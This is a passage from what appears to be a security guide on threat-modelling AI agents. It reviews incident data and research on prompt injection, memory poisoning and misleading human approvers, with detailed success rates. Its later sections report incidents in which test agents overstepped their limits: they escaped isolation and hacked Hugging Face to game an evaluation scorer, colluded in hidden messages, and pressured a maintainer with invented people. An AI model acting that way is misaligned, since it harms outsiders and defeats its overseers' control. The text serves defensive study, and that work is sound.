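*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidates, from which they merged 115 duplicates. They required each event to have a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation to support it, and left out another 52 leads that didn't.

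The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The registry counts this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, an attack close to the office's attack B. The registry counts this as a demonstration because no harm to a customer was documented.

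The distinction makes a large difference to the totals:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm, but this figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. If researchers published 200 more harmless demonstrations, it would fall to about 27%, even if no agent had become safer. Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a system based on generative AI acted by itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Removing the security research site embracethered.com alone raises that share to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

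The registry is weak evidence that the accounts office's approval click prevents harm. Among the 336 records, realised harm occurred in 8% of those involving agents that need a person's approval and in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But only 25 records involve agents that need approval, and 23 of those are reported flaws or research demonstrations, which rarely involve realised harm for any kind of agent. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every group had the same mix of disclosure types, the figures became 41% and 45%. They caution that the approval group has too few real events to support even the adjusted figure. The office's own test, in which the red team misled the approver in 12 of 20 campaigns, is much better evidence about its clerks.

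Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to check the coverage of InjecAgent, a published set of 1,054 test cases for indirect prompt injection. Its creators made the cases by combining 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks. The registry sorts incidents into twelve "surfaces", or parts of agent systems where things go wrong. InjecAgent's cases fall on three of them:

| Surface | Test cases | Share |
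|---|---|---|
| Assistants for companies | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine | 0 | 0% |

The nine without cases include memory stores, plugins and multi-agent systems. InjecAgent's results could therefore help the office assess attacks B and E, but they provide little evidence about A or C, however many cases the assistant passed. All 1,054 cases also involve an attacker, so none resembles the 92 failures that occurred without one. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for such failures by varying an agent's workload, permissions and starting state without adding hostile content.

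The figure of three surfaces depends partly on how tools were matched to surfaces. InjecAgent runs its cases in one generic test program. Taken literally, that program belongs to a different surface, agent frameworks. InjecAgent was designed to test indirect injection, so the result is a problem only for someone who treats a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general.

Kumar and colleagues warn repeatedly against using their counts to measure how common incidents are. Nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed, so the counts can't be converted into rates. The counts also depend on who publishes, and people seldom report an attack that a defence stopped. A campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, the same as an event with one victim. The researchers searched in English, so the registry may miss events outside English-speaking countries.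 For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how the agent's safeguards performed, so the registry can't be used to determine whether OWASP's "defense effect" is real.

Some of the coding also needs independent checking. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person reviewed every record but could see those labels. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

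### Why tests and incident records can disagree

An attack appears in an incident record only if someone tries it, it succeeds or at least attracts attention, and someone reports it. For successful attacks, the expected number of records is roughly:

recorded incidents = campaigns × chance of success × chance that someone detects and reports it

A red team estimates only the chance that an attack succeeds. Two attacks can therefore rank in one order in a test and in the opposite order in the records, even if both sources are accurate.

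Suppose many companies use assistants like the office's, and the red team's success rates hold for all of them. In a year, attackers run 1,000 campaigns with injected emails (B) and 200 with malicious plugins (C). Companies rarely notice that an email made an assistant send out a file, so they report only 1% of successful B campaigns. Security firms search for malicious plugins and publish what they find, so half of successful C campaigns become public.

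| | B. Injected email | C. Malicious plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns in a year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Success rate in the test | 45% | 30% |
| Successful attacks | 450 | 60 |
| Chance that a success becomes public | 1% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 4.5 | 30 |

The incident database would contain nearly seven times as many plugin attacks as email attacks, although email attacks succeeded more than seven times as often. Ranking the two by incident count would give the wrong order, while using only the test would give the right order but greatly underestimate the gap.

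Tests and incident records also cover different systems. The office's red team attacked one version of one assistant, while the registry covers many products over almost five years, some of which their makers have since changed or withdrawn. The office's assistant may therefore withstand an attack that caused many incidents in 2025, or be vulnerable to one that is too new to have caused any.

OWASP combines expert judgment and incident counts in a single ranking, which is convenient for a list that thousands of companies will use. A single company is better off estimating the chance that a campaign succeeds from test results and the number of campaigns per year from incident records. It can then tell whether an attack moved up in the ranking because it works more often than expected or because more people are trying it.

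Finding an attack in incident records is more informative than finding none. One well-documented case of criminals poisoning an agent's memory would refute the claim that nobody attempts it. If the office searched the registry and found no such case, it would learn very little, because a company whose assistant paid a fraudster might record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud and never examine the assistant's memory.

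## When an attack ranked high fails in testing

The office ranked memory poisoning (attack A) first, but the red team diverted a payment in only 1 of 20 campaigns. The office needs to know why the other 19 failed before it moves A down the list, because several possible reasons are unrelated to the assistant's security.

There are seven explanations to check, in this order:

1. The attack never reached the agent.
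2. Someone misjudged the results.
3. The attacker was weak, or never changed the attack.
4. The test setting was unrealistic.
5. The agent lacked the ability to carry out the attack.
6. A defence stopped it.
7. The attack doesn't work the way the threat model assumed.

This order saves effort because reading a mail log takes minutes, while working out why a memory system ignored a note may take weeks and would be pointless if the assistant never received the email. The office has a lasting reason to lower A's rank only if a defence worked or an assumption about how the attack works was mistaken.

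### Delivery and scoring

The logs should show the hostile text in the model's input. If it isn't there, the test gives no evidence of how the model handles the attack. When a hostile email doesn't reach the model, the result may still count as a successful defence if the office's usual filter removed the email, but not if the test network lost it.

In memory poisoning, the text also has to reach the agent's memory, and agents save memories at different times. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes agents that save something when told to, or when it seems worth keeping, and others that save a summary only when the session ends or the model's input is nearly full. Pulipaka and colleagues note that in some systems a separate program saves memories later. A tester who sends an email and looks in the memory a minute afterwards could record a failure before the assistant has tried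 to save anything. The tester can easily check for this by sending a harmless fact by the same route. If the assistant doesn't save that either, the problem is probably in the test.

Scoring errors are likely when testers look for exact wording, since many memory systems rewrite what they store. Yang and colleagues therefore count poison as stored if it survives verbatim, paraphrased or in part. They also track copies, because an agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a record of what it did. In their tests with refined attacks on Graphiti, one of the five memory systems, 18% of the later tasks that retrieved poison found only copies, so a tester who followed only the original entry would have missed them. If scoring is the problem, a second person who reviews the "failed" campaigns will find successes among them.

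### The attacker, the setting and the agent's ability

A weak attack can make a vulnerable agent look secure. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two ways to plant false memories about users' preferences and beliefs. The first, an existing method, hides the false memory in a fake user review. The second uses text that a program refined by analyzing its own failed attempts. GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the false memories with the first method and 99.8% with the second. A red team that knew only the fake-review method would have reported that the model was almost immune.

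An attack can also succeed at one step but usually fail at the next. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested a standard prompt injection from a published benchmark on agents with long-term memory. The agents stored the injection about as often as they stored the paper's own attack text. But the injection affected their later behaviour at most 16.7% of the time, partly because they seldom retrieved it, compared with about 60% for the paper's text.

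If another attacker succeeds with the same access and budget, that is evidence that the first attacker was weak. A failure also becomes less informative as attack methods improve. *MemIncept*, for example, presents an attack in which a set of harmless-looking queries work together. Its premise is that earlier attacks tended to be either effective but conspicuous or well hidden but weak.

An unrealistic test can make an attack too easy, which is the usual worry, but it can also leave out something the attack needs. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents moved between office work, travel, banking and chat. In 25% of runs on Graphiti, the attack worked at least once during a later task of the kind it targeted. It never worked during any other kind of task, so a test with no later tasks of the targeted kind would have recorded a success rate of zero. To find out whether an unrealistic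 setting caused the failure, the tester can make one condition at a time more like the real office and see whether the success rate rises.

Some agents fail to carry out an attack because they aren't capable enough. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, an agent using the MemoryOS memory system and the small model Llama 3.1 8B followed poisoned memories only 42% of the time. It also struggled with its ordinary tasks, asking for more information or using the wrong tool. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that security tests on models without basic competence mean little.

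Testers can have a legitimate user openly ask for the same action to see whether the agent can perform it at all. If an accounts assistant can't change a supplier's bank details when a clerk tells it to, its failure to do so for a fraudster isn't evidence of security. The attack should then keep its high rank, because the next model upgrade may well give the assistant that ability.

### A defence or a mistaken assumption

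Before crediting a defence, the office needs to see that the attack fails with the defence on and succeeds with it off, and that ordinary work continues with it on. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* shows why ordinary work needs checking. It describes a filter that gives each candidate memory a trust score and admits only those that score well. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which blocked the poison but left the agent without a memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 were malicious.

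The result also depends on the attacker and the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested warnings, refined by a program, that told models not to form memories from instructions in outside documents. On Kimi K2.6, the warnings cut the storage of false memories about users from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attack program could adapt to them. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate with the warnings was zero against both attacks.

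The agent's reply can help explain why the attack failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often openly refused to save a false memory, while other models more often ignored the text and carried on. An open refusal suggests that the model recognised the attack. If the model ignores the text, the reason is less clear, because it may have recognised the attack or the attack may have been poorly written.

If none of these explanations fits, the threat model may be wrong about how the attack works. For example, an agent can store a false memory but fail to retrieve it later. The memory system Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, Yang and colleagues found that Graphiti had stored the poison word for word but returned facts that left it out. In their tests with unrefined attacks, Graphiti stored the poison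 in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks.

The office can test such an assumption by doing the suspect step by hand. If someone puts the false note directly in the assistant's input and the assistant drafts the fraudulent payment, the attack is failing earlier, at storage or retrieval.

### Two very different results for one attack

Research on a memory attack called MINJA shows how much these explanations matter. Dong and colleagues designed it for agents whose users all share a memory. The attacker is an ordinary user whose queries lead the agent to write false records itself. In a hospital, the agent might falsely record that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the false records and looks up the second patient instead.

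The current version of the paper reports average rates of 98.2% for insertion and 76.8% for attack success, replacing its early figures of over 95% and over 70%. An attack counts as successful if the agent's response to the victim's query contains the attacker's reasoning. The attack success rate was above 70% in three of six combinations of agent, model and dataset.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested this attack on a health-record agent that already had six legitimate memories. Four were about unrelated health questions, and two were correct answers to other questions about the victim.

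| Model | Memory at the start | Insertion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six legitimate memories | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Six legitimate memories | 99.95% | 0% |

Most of the seven explanations can't account for these drops. The attacker sent the same kinds of prompts in both conditions, so a weak attacker can't be the reason. The results with an empty memory show that the attack reached the agent and that the agent could carry it out. The filter can't be the reason either, because the researchers had not yet added it. The main change was to the memory, so the legitimate memories probably weakened the attack.

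For each question, the agent retrieved at most three memories, choosing those whose text needed the fewest single-character changes to match the question. When the memory started empty, the agent could retrieve only the attacker's records. When it started with the six legitimate memories, the agent could retrieve those instead. The doctor's question mentioned only the victim's number, so correct memories with only that number tended to match it better than false ones that also contained the other patient's number.

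Two further experiments support this account. Doubling the attacker's prompts from two to four made no significant difference, as expected if the agent still retrieved correct memories ahead of malicious ones. Raising the number of memories retrieved from three to ten increased attack success from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to about 27% on Llama. With six legitimate memories and four malicious ones, retrieving ten would return all of them. The attack still worked less often than it had with an empty memory, so correct examples may also help the model ignore false ones it has retrieved.

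The attack seems to have failed at different steps on the two models. On GPT-4o-mini, the false record usually didn't reach the model's input. On Llama, the agent accepted nearly every false record and still gave no wrong answers. But the health-record study uses "insertion" loosely, explaining the GPT-4o-mini figure as a failure to retrieve the false record and the Llama figure as success in storing it. The Llama result therefore doesn't show whether the agent failed to retrieve the records or retrieved them and ignored them. Dong and colleagues define insertion differently, as the agent producing the attacker's reasoning in response to the attacker's own query.

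The health-record study is also small, with one pair of patients, one question, 50 variants of the attacker's prompt and two small models that are now old. Some of its percentages are impossible with 50 trials, so the number of trials behind them is unclear. Searching a memory by character changes is crude, and many agents match by meaning instead. Using only one pair is a serious limitation, because Dong and colleagues found success rates from 43% to 77% across nine pairs of patients in otherwise identical tests.

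Still, MINJA's results show the same effect in one setting. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary queries mixed in with the attack, none of them about the victim, from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another set and hardly changed on a shopping task. They suggest that questions in the first set are short and alike, which makes it harder for the agent to find the malicious records among the others. The health-record study argues that a real hospital's millions of records would make the attack very hard. That may be true of some systems, but the shopping result is a reason not to assume it.

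### Why a low result doesn't remove the threat

Despite the fall from 62% to 6.67%, Pulipaka and colleagues' tests on real products suggest that memory poisoning can work outside the laboratory. They tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and planted the intended memory in 24 cases on each. On Kimi, they succeeded in 22 of 25. They chose attacks that had already worked in their main experiments, so 24 out of 25 greatly overstates how often a new attack would work, but the results do show that the products' own protections did not stop most of them.

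The effect of a planted memory depends heavily on what the user later asks for. With false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs, the complete attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model. In unrelated conversations, it succeeded at most 1% of the time. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the highest success rate was 66% on related tasks and 5% on unrelated ones. A false memory about a supplier's bank account is therefore most dangerous when someone pays that supplier, which is also when the assistant has most reason to retrieve its correct notes about the supplier.

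Yang and colleagues tested the effect of history more thoroughly than the health-record study did. They added one piece of hostile text to something the agent read in its first task, then followed the agent through up to 59 more tasks. The memory started empty in one set of runs, while in another the agent first stored about 48 harmless conversations, or some 500 messages. The table compares the two sets for the five memory systems, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

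| Memory system | Runs in which the attack worked at least once: empty memory | After a long history | Later tasks in which the system retrieved poison: empty memory | After a long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 47% | 31% | 70% | 38% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| Letta | 38% | 0% | 56% | 8% |
| Mem0 | 32% | 22% | 38% | 19% |
| Memora | 60% | 45% | 74% | 44% |

A long history weakened the attack on every system but stopped it only on Letta. The systems stored the poison about as often as before and mostly differed in how often they retrieved it, which fits the results for GPT-4o-mini in the health-record study. But these histories were general conversations that contained no correct information about the subject of the attack. A history full of correct bank details might protect an assistant more, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

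Letta's results show how misleading a single rating can be. Of the five systems, Letta had the highest share of later tasks affected by the attack when it had no history (14%) and the lowest when it had one (0%). Yang and colleagues think the existing memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory, which it gives the model in every session.

The wording of the attack also affected how often it worked. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hostile text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs. In tests that started with an empty memory and kept to one kind of task, rewriting raised the share of runs in which the attack worked at least once from 17% to 51% on Letta and from 46% to 71% on A-MEM, but only from 25% to 30% on Graphiti. When the rewritten text arrived halfway through the tasks instead of at the start, the share fell to 12% on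 Letta but barely changed on Mem0.

An attack's success also depends on the language model. The refined text affected 46% of later tasks on Letta with GPT-5.6 Luna and 5% with GPT-5.4 mini. That comparison is a little unfair, since the text had been refined against Luna.

Together, these results suggest that memory poisoning is likely to work if the memory system readily retrieves what it has stored, few memories compete with the false one, and the agent later gets a task related to it. If any of these conditions changes, the success rate may fall sharply. Neither 76.8% nor 6.67% is a sensible estimate for memory poisoning in general. Microsoft found that red teams often succeeded with it on deployed agents, which is another reason not to treat the lower figure as typical. A single "memory poisoning" entry in a threat model should probably be split by memory system and by what the agent's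 memory already contains.

### Attack A's one success in 20

The office can now run the same checks on attack A, because it had predicted the outcome of each step and the test logs show where the campaigns stopped.

| Step | Predicted, out of 20 campaigns | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the false details | 16 | 17 |
| It retrieves them when preparing a payment | 15.6 | 5 |
| It puts them in the draft payment | 15 | 2 |
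| The clerk approves the payment | 12 | 1 |

Neither delivery nor scoring was the problem. The email filter stopped 38 of the red team's 200 emails, but several got through in every campaign, and the assistant stored the false details slightly more often than predicted. To check the scoring, someone outside the red team compared the payment records with the list of attacker accounts and found no other diverted payments.

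The setting was realistic because the red team used a copy of the assistant with its full memory, and the office paid the supplier during every campaign. The assistant was also able to redirect payments. When a clerk openly told it that a supplier had changed banks, it used the new account for the next payment in nine out of ten trials.

By far the biggest gap between prediction and result was at retrieval. The office expected the assistant to find nearly every false note it had stored, but it found only 5 of 17. No deliberate defence explains the attack's failure. The clerks saw only two fraudulent drafts and stopped one, which is too little evidence to judge how well they catch fraud.

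The assistant's notes show why the attack failed. The assistant overwrites a supplier's old bank details when a clerk reports a change, but when the change is reported by email, it adds a note and keeps the old ones. The supplier in the test had been sending invoices for years, so the assistant had dozens of correct notes about it and usually retrieved those. The threat model had assumed that an email could replace the details.

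To test this explanation, the red team deletes the correct notes about the supplier and runs ten more campaigns with the same kinds of emails. The assistant stores the false details in nine campaigns, retrieves them in eight and uses them in seven drafts, and the clerks approve six of those drafts. If the old notes made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 1 in 20 and 6 in 10 would arise by chance only about once in 500 tests.

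So the forecast of 0.60 looks far too high for a supplier the office has paid for years, and about right for one it has never paid. Averaging the two cases would be a mistake, because a fraudster can choose which supplier to impersonate. News of a large new contract is often public, so an attacker could use it to find a supplier the office has never paid, where the attack is more likely to succeed.

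One of the seven explanations remains partly unresolved. The red team revised its emails after reading the assistant's replies, but it couldn't see the memory, so it couldn't tell which wording made the assistant retrieve a note. An attacker who practised on a copy of the same memory system, as Yang and colleagues' program did, might succeed more often against regular suppliers too. The office should test an attack developed this way before relying on the old notes for protection.

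Nobody designed the old notes as a defence, so an update could remove their effect without anyone noticing. In the health-record study, retrieving ten memories instead of three restored much of the attack's success. The office should therefore repeat the test whenever its supplier changes how many notes the assistant retrieves or how it chooses them.

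## When testing finds attacks the threat model missed or ranked low

Memory poisoning succeeded far less often than the office had forecast, but the red team misled the approver (attack D) in 12 of 20 campaigns (60%), compared with a forecast of 10%. An underestimated attack is usually more urgent than an overestimated one, because the office may have no defence against an attack it thought unlikely to work.

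Three errors can lead to such a surprise. The team may have listed the attack but ranked it too low, as the office did with D. It may have left out a route by which a listed attacker can reach a listed asset. Or it may have left out a kind of attacker.

Telling these errors apart is useful because they take different amounts of work to correct. An attack ranked too low needs a new number in one row of the table, while a missing route needs a new row with its own estimates and tests. A missing attacker can affect every row, since each probability was estimated for someone with particular access and aims. If the office had considered only outside fraudsters and then learned that staff in other departments could message the assistant, it would have to reconsider how well all six attacks would work for a dishonest colleague.

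### Microsoft's forecast and a year of testing

Microsoft's list of agent failures is a rare public case of a threat model that its makers later compared with test results. The first version, an April 2025 white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues titled *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, lists 27 kinds of failure, of which 16 concern security and 11 concern safety, such as bias. The paper treats ten of the 27 as new with agents and the other 17 as older problems that agents make worse.

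When Microsoft announced the first version, it listed red teaming of its own agents first among its three sources, though its description of the second version says the first drew on interviews, threat modeling and early experience. Some of the predictions were therefore already test findings, so their later success is less impressive. The same red team wrote the forecast and ran the tests, so it may have looked hardest for the failures it expected.

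Several predictions did hold. In a May 2025 press article, *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, Pete Bryan of Microsoft's red team named compromised agents, indirect prompt injection, bypassing human approval, and memory poisoning as the four most immediate problems. In its white paper, Microsoft called indirect injection potentially the most significant failure because it threatens any agent that reads outside material and can lead to other failures. After the year of testing, Microsoft reported that injection was still the most reliable way into an agent. Its red team saw injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency" and approval bypass at "very high frequency".

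That supports three of Bryan's four choices. Microsoft gives no frequency for compromised agents and has since separated out "goal hijacking", in which an attacker changes an agent's goal without taking full control of the agent.

Microsoft also says that the year of testing falsified some of its predictions. Its announcement identifies some of the correct predictions but none of the wrong ones, so readers can't work out how accurate the forecast was overall. A predicted failure that the announcement leaves out may still be a real risk. Jailbreaks that spread between agents, for example, would rarely turn up if few of the tested systems contained several agents.

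The announcement also describes frequency without giving the number of engagements or attempts. "High frequency" could mean that an attack worked in most engagements or in most attempts. The red team has published totals before. Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025) reports more than 80 operations covering more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Without similar figures for the year of agent testing, the accounts office can use the findings to decide what to test first, but it can't turn them into probabilities for its table.

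### The attack on the approver

Approval can fail even when the approver is alert. In some systems the model decides when to ask a person, and Microsoft's red team found ways to influence that decision. In several engagements, hostile outside content led to serious harm without anyone having to click anything after starting the agent. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* quotes a later Microsoft report that, for the same reason, calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk".

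In the office's case, the payment system requires the clerk's click, so the assistant can't skip it. But the clerk reads a summary the assistant wrote, and if the assistant has accepted a fraudster's story, the summary will repeat it. The click then confirms only that the summary looks reasonable, and a fraudster can arrange that much more easily than they can get a payment past a phone call to the supplier.

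Microsoft had flagged this weakness in 2025, but the office underrated it, probably because its threat model listed the clerk as a defence. A team that has listed something as a defence can easily forget to list the attacks on it.

### The seven additions

Microsoft's second version added seven categories, but not all of them were omissions from the first. Goal hijacking refines an existing entry. So does plugin abuse, since the first version covered compromised functions but came out before the industry had settled on standard ways of connecting plugins to agents. The new category for agents that claim a false identity or permissions they don't have is close to the original entry on impersonation.

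Attacks through what an agent sees on a screen are a clearer case of a missing route. Agents that operate a screen moved from research into products only after the first version came out, so it seems harsh to fault the forecast for omitting them. But a company can end up with the same gap as soon as a supplier's update lets the company's assistant use a screen.

Other attack routes grew just as quickly. The public catalogue of software flaws gained 99 entries in 2025 for software related to the Model Context Protocol, now the usual standard for connecting models to tools. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, came out in January 2026, and its plugin marketplace soon contained 336 malicious plugins. A threat model from April 2025 could have listed malicious plugins but included far too low an estimate of their number.

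Capability disclosure was also an addition, though the underlying weakness was familiar. It happens when an agent reveals which tools it has, how its instructions are organised or what triggers a request for approval. Such a leak is mostly an embarrassment in a chatbot, but in many of the red team's most damaging attacks on agents, the attackers first needed these details, which they often got by asking. A team that scores disclosure by its direct harm will rank it near the bottom, as the office did with attack F.

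Microsoft's finding doesn't show how much the details helped, because a red team that was refused the details might have found them some other way. The office could measure this by having two groups of testers run the same attack and giving only one group the assistant's list of tools. If the informed group succeeded in 12 of 20 campaigns and the other in 8 of 20, the best estimate would be that disclosure adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, though with so few campaigns a gap of that size could easily be luck.

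### Ordinary weaknesses

A threat model for an AI agent tends to concentrate on what is new about AI agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* suggests that this can be a poor guide to what works. Over six months, the chipmaker's red team assessed a range of agents, most of them connected to a chat service, and kept finding the same four weaknesses:

- The agent responded to people who had no business using it.
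- Its tools could run any program code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and access keys stored as plain text.

Lack of access control was the most common of the four weaknesses. Several agents held the credentials of individual employees but would respond to anyone authorised to use the internal network. Security teams were dealing with all four weaknesses long before language models.

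Microsoft's results are similar. Its red team often exploited indirect injection, memory poisoning and approval bypass, all of which the white paper lists as older problems that agents make worse. None is among the ten problems it lists as new. The older problems also include incorrect permissions and insufficient isolation, which cover much of what NVIDIA found.

This doesn't prove that new attacks are unimportant. NVIDIA gives no counts, and Microsoft doesn't report how often it tried the ten new failures. An outside fraudster also gains less from a missing access check than a tester who is already on the internal network. Evidence about real attackers is mixed as well. According to Mondaq, malicious links passed through model and tool outputs made up 52% of the attack activity, successful or not, that Microsoft observed against AI systems in its Azure cloud over 90 days. Jailbreaks made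 up 16%, and abuse of identities and credentials only 10%.

Ranking the two kinds of problem against each other may be a mistake, because most serious attacks need both. An injected email puts a hostile instruction in front of the model, and ordinary permissions determine what the agent can do if it follows that instruction. When an agent had strict limits on outgoing connections, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent, which made them slower and their results less reliable. If the accounts assistant could send files only to addresses that a clerk had approved, attack B would usually fail however persuasive the email was. Checking what the agent is allowed to do may take an afternoon, so an office should do that before it spends a month on an exotic attack.

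### An attacker nobody had listed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that are in the versions its customers use. According to its technical report on the incident, each agent ran in its own isolated environment. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

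The isolation therefore depended on the assumptions that agents in separate environments couldn't work together and that they couldn't use the shared service to reach other systems. Both assumptions were wrong. Agents left messages for one another through the service and exploited unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

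OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to the agents' records for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

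Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, as did early press reports. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers. But the agents' written reasoning showed they expected the scoring program to check how they had got those answers, and the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how that program worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

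The two accounts are compatible, because 700 agents could have had different reasons. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the most common reason was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it, while some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to credentials. These findings are based on about 1,300 very long transcripts, which the investigators read largely with the help of AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

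Tasks that no model had ever solved seem to have contributed a lot. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, they were 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

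The usual way to estimate how often attackers will try something, by considering what they want, works poorly here. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the agents chose Hugging Face because it looked like a shortcut to something else, so a company can become a target even if its own data is worth little to the attacker. The magazine suggests that companies ask what an attacker could achieve by going through them. An attacker might go through the accounts office, for example, to reach its suppliers, who trust its email address.

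OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. But one incident gives little basis for estimating how many such attacks to expect. Microsoft, as quoted by Mondaq, reports that humans still direct most of the campaigns it observes. The agent that did most of the damage also ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents compromised systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product.

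OpenAI had considered misbehaving agents, since it had built controls against unauthorised network traffic. But it had planned for one agent trying to get out of its environment, and it faced hundreds that shared what they learned. Most threat models for agents, including the accounts office's, cover less than OpenAI's did. They treat the agent as something that attackers manipulate, but no attacker manipulated the agents in this case.

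Microsoft's white paper came close to covering the problem when it noted that an agent's goals can drift without any attack and that an agent can have effects outside its intended environment. But each of the seven later additions describes something an adversary exploits. By October 2026, a Microsoft executive was warning that agents may collude "without needing to be compromised", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*.

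### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. These figures are useful because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

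| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

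The conditions made such behaviour easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its test environment. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

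For Mythos 5, 9 runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single line of activity. The 21% therefore describes one model in one exercise and would be a bad forecast for an accounts assistant doing ordinary work with its filters on.

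AISI had considered the risk of giving agents internet access and accepted it for earlier models, but it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A risk rating in a threat model can be correct when someone assigns it and become too low as models grow more capable.

### Searching for what is missing

Unscripted testing is the most direct way to find attacks the threat model omits. The accounts office now uses the six days it had reserved for this, with a tester who hasn't seen the model.

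On the fourth day, the tester sends an email that leads the assistant to write to one of the company's customers from the office's real address, saying that the company has changed banks. A real customer would now pay the fraudster. No clerk has approved the message, because approval applies only to payments that the office makes.

This is a missing route. The threat model included the attacker and the email, but the team had thought only about money leaving the company's account and overlooked money coming in. The office still needs to estimate how often the attack works and how much its customers owe.

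The tester would have found nothing by questioning the language model alone, because the weakness lay in what the assistant could send and to whom. Microsoft warns that testing only the model also misses attacks that bypass the approver or build up over a long session.

Two such testers can give a rough idea of how many attacks remain to be found. Suppose one finds six unlisted attacks and the other finds five, including three that the first also found. The second tester found half of the first tester's attacks. If that tester also found half of all the unlisted attacks, there are about ten in total. Together the two testers found eight, so about two remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because both testers will tend to find the easy attacks, and it doesn't count attacks that neither could have thought of.

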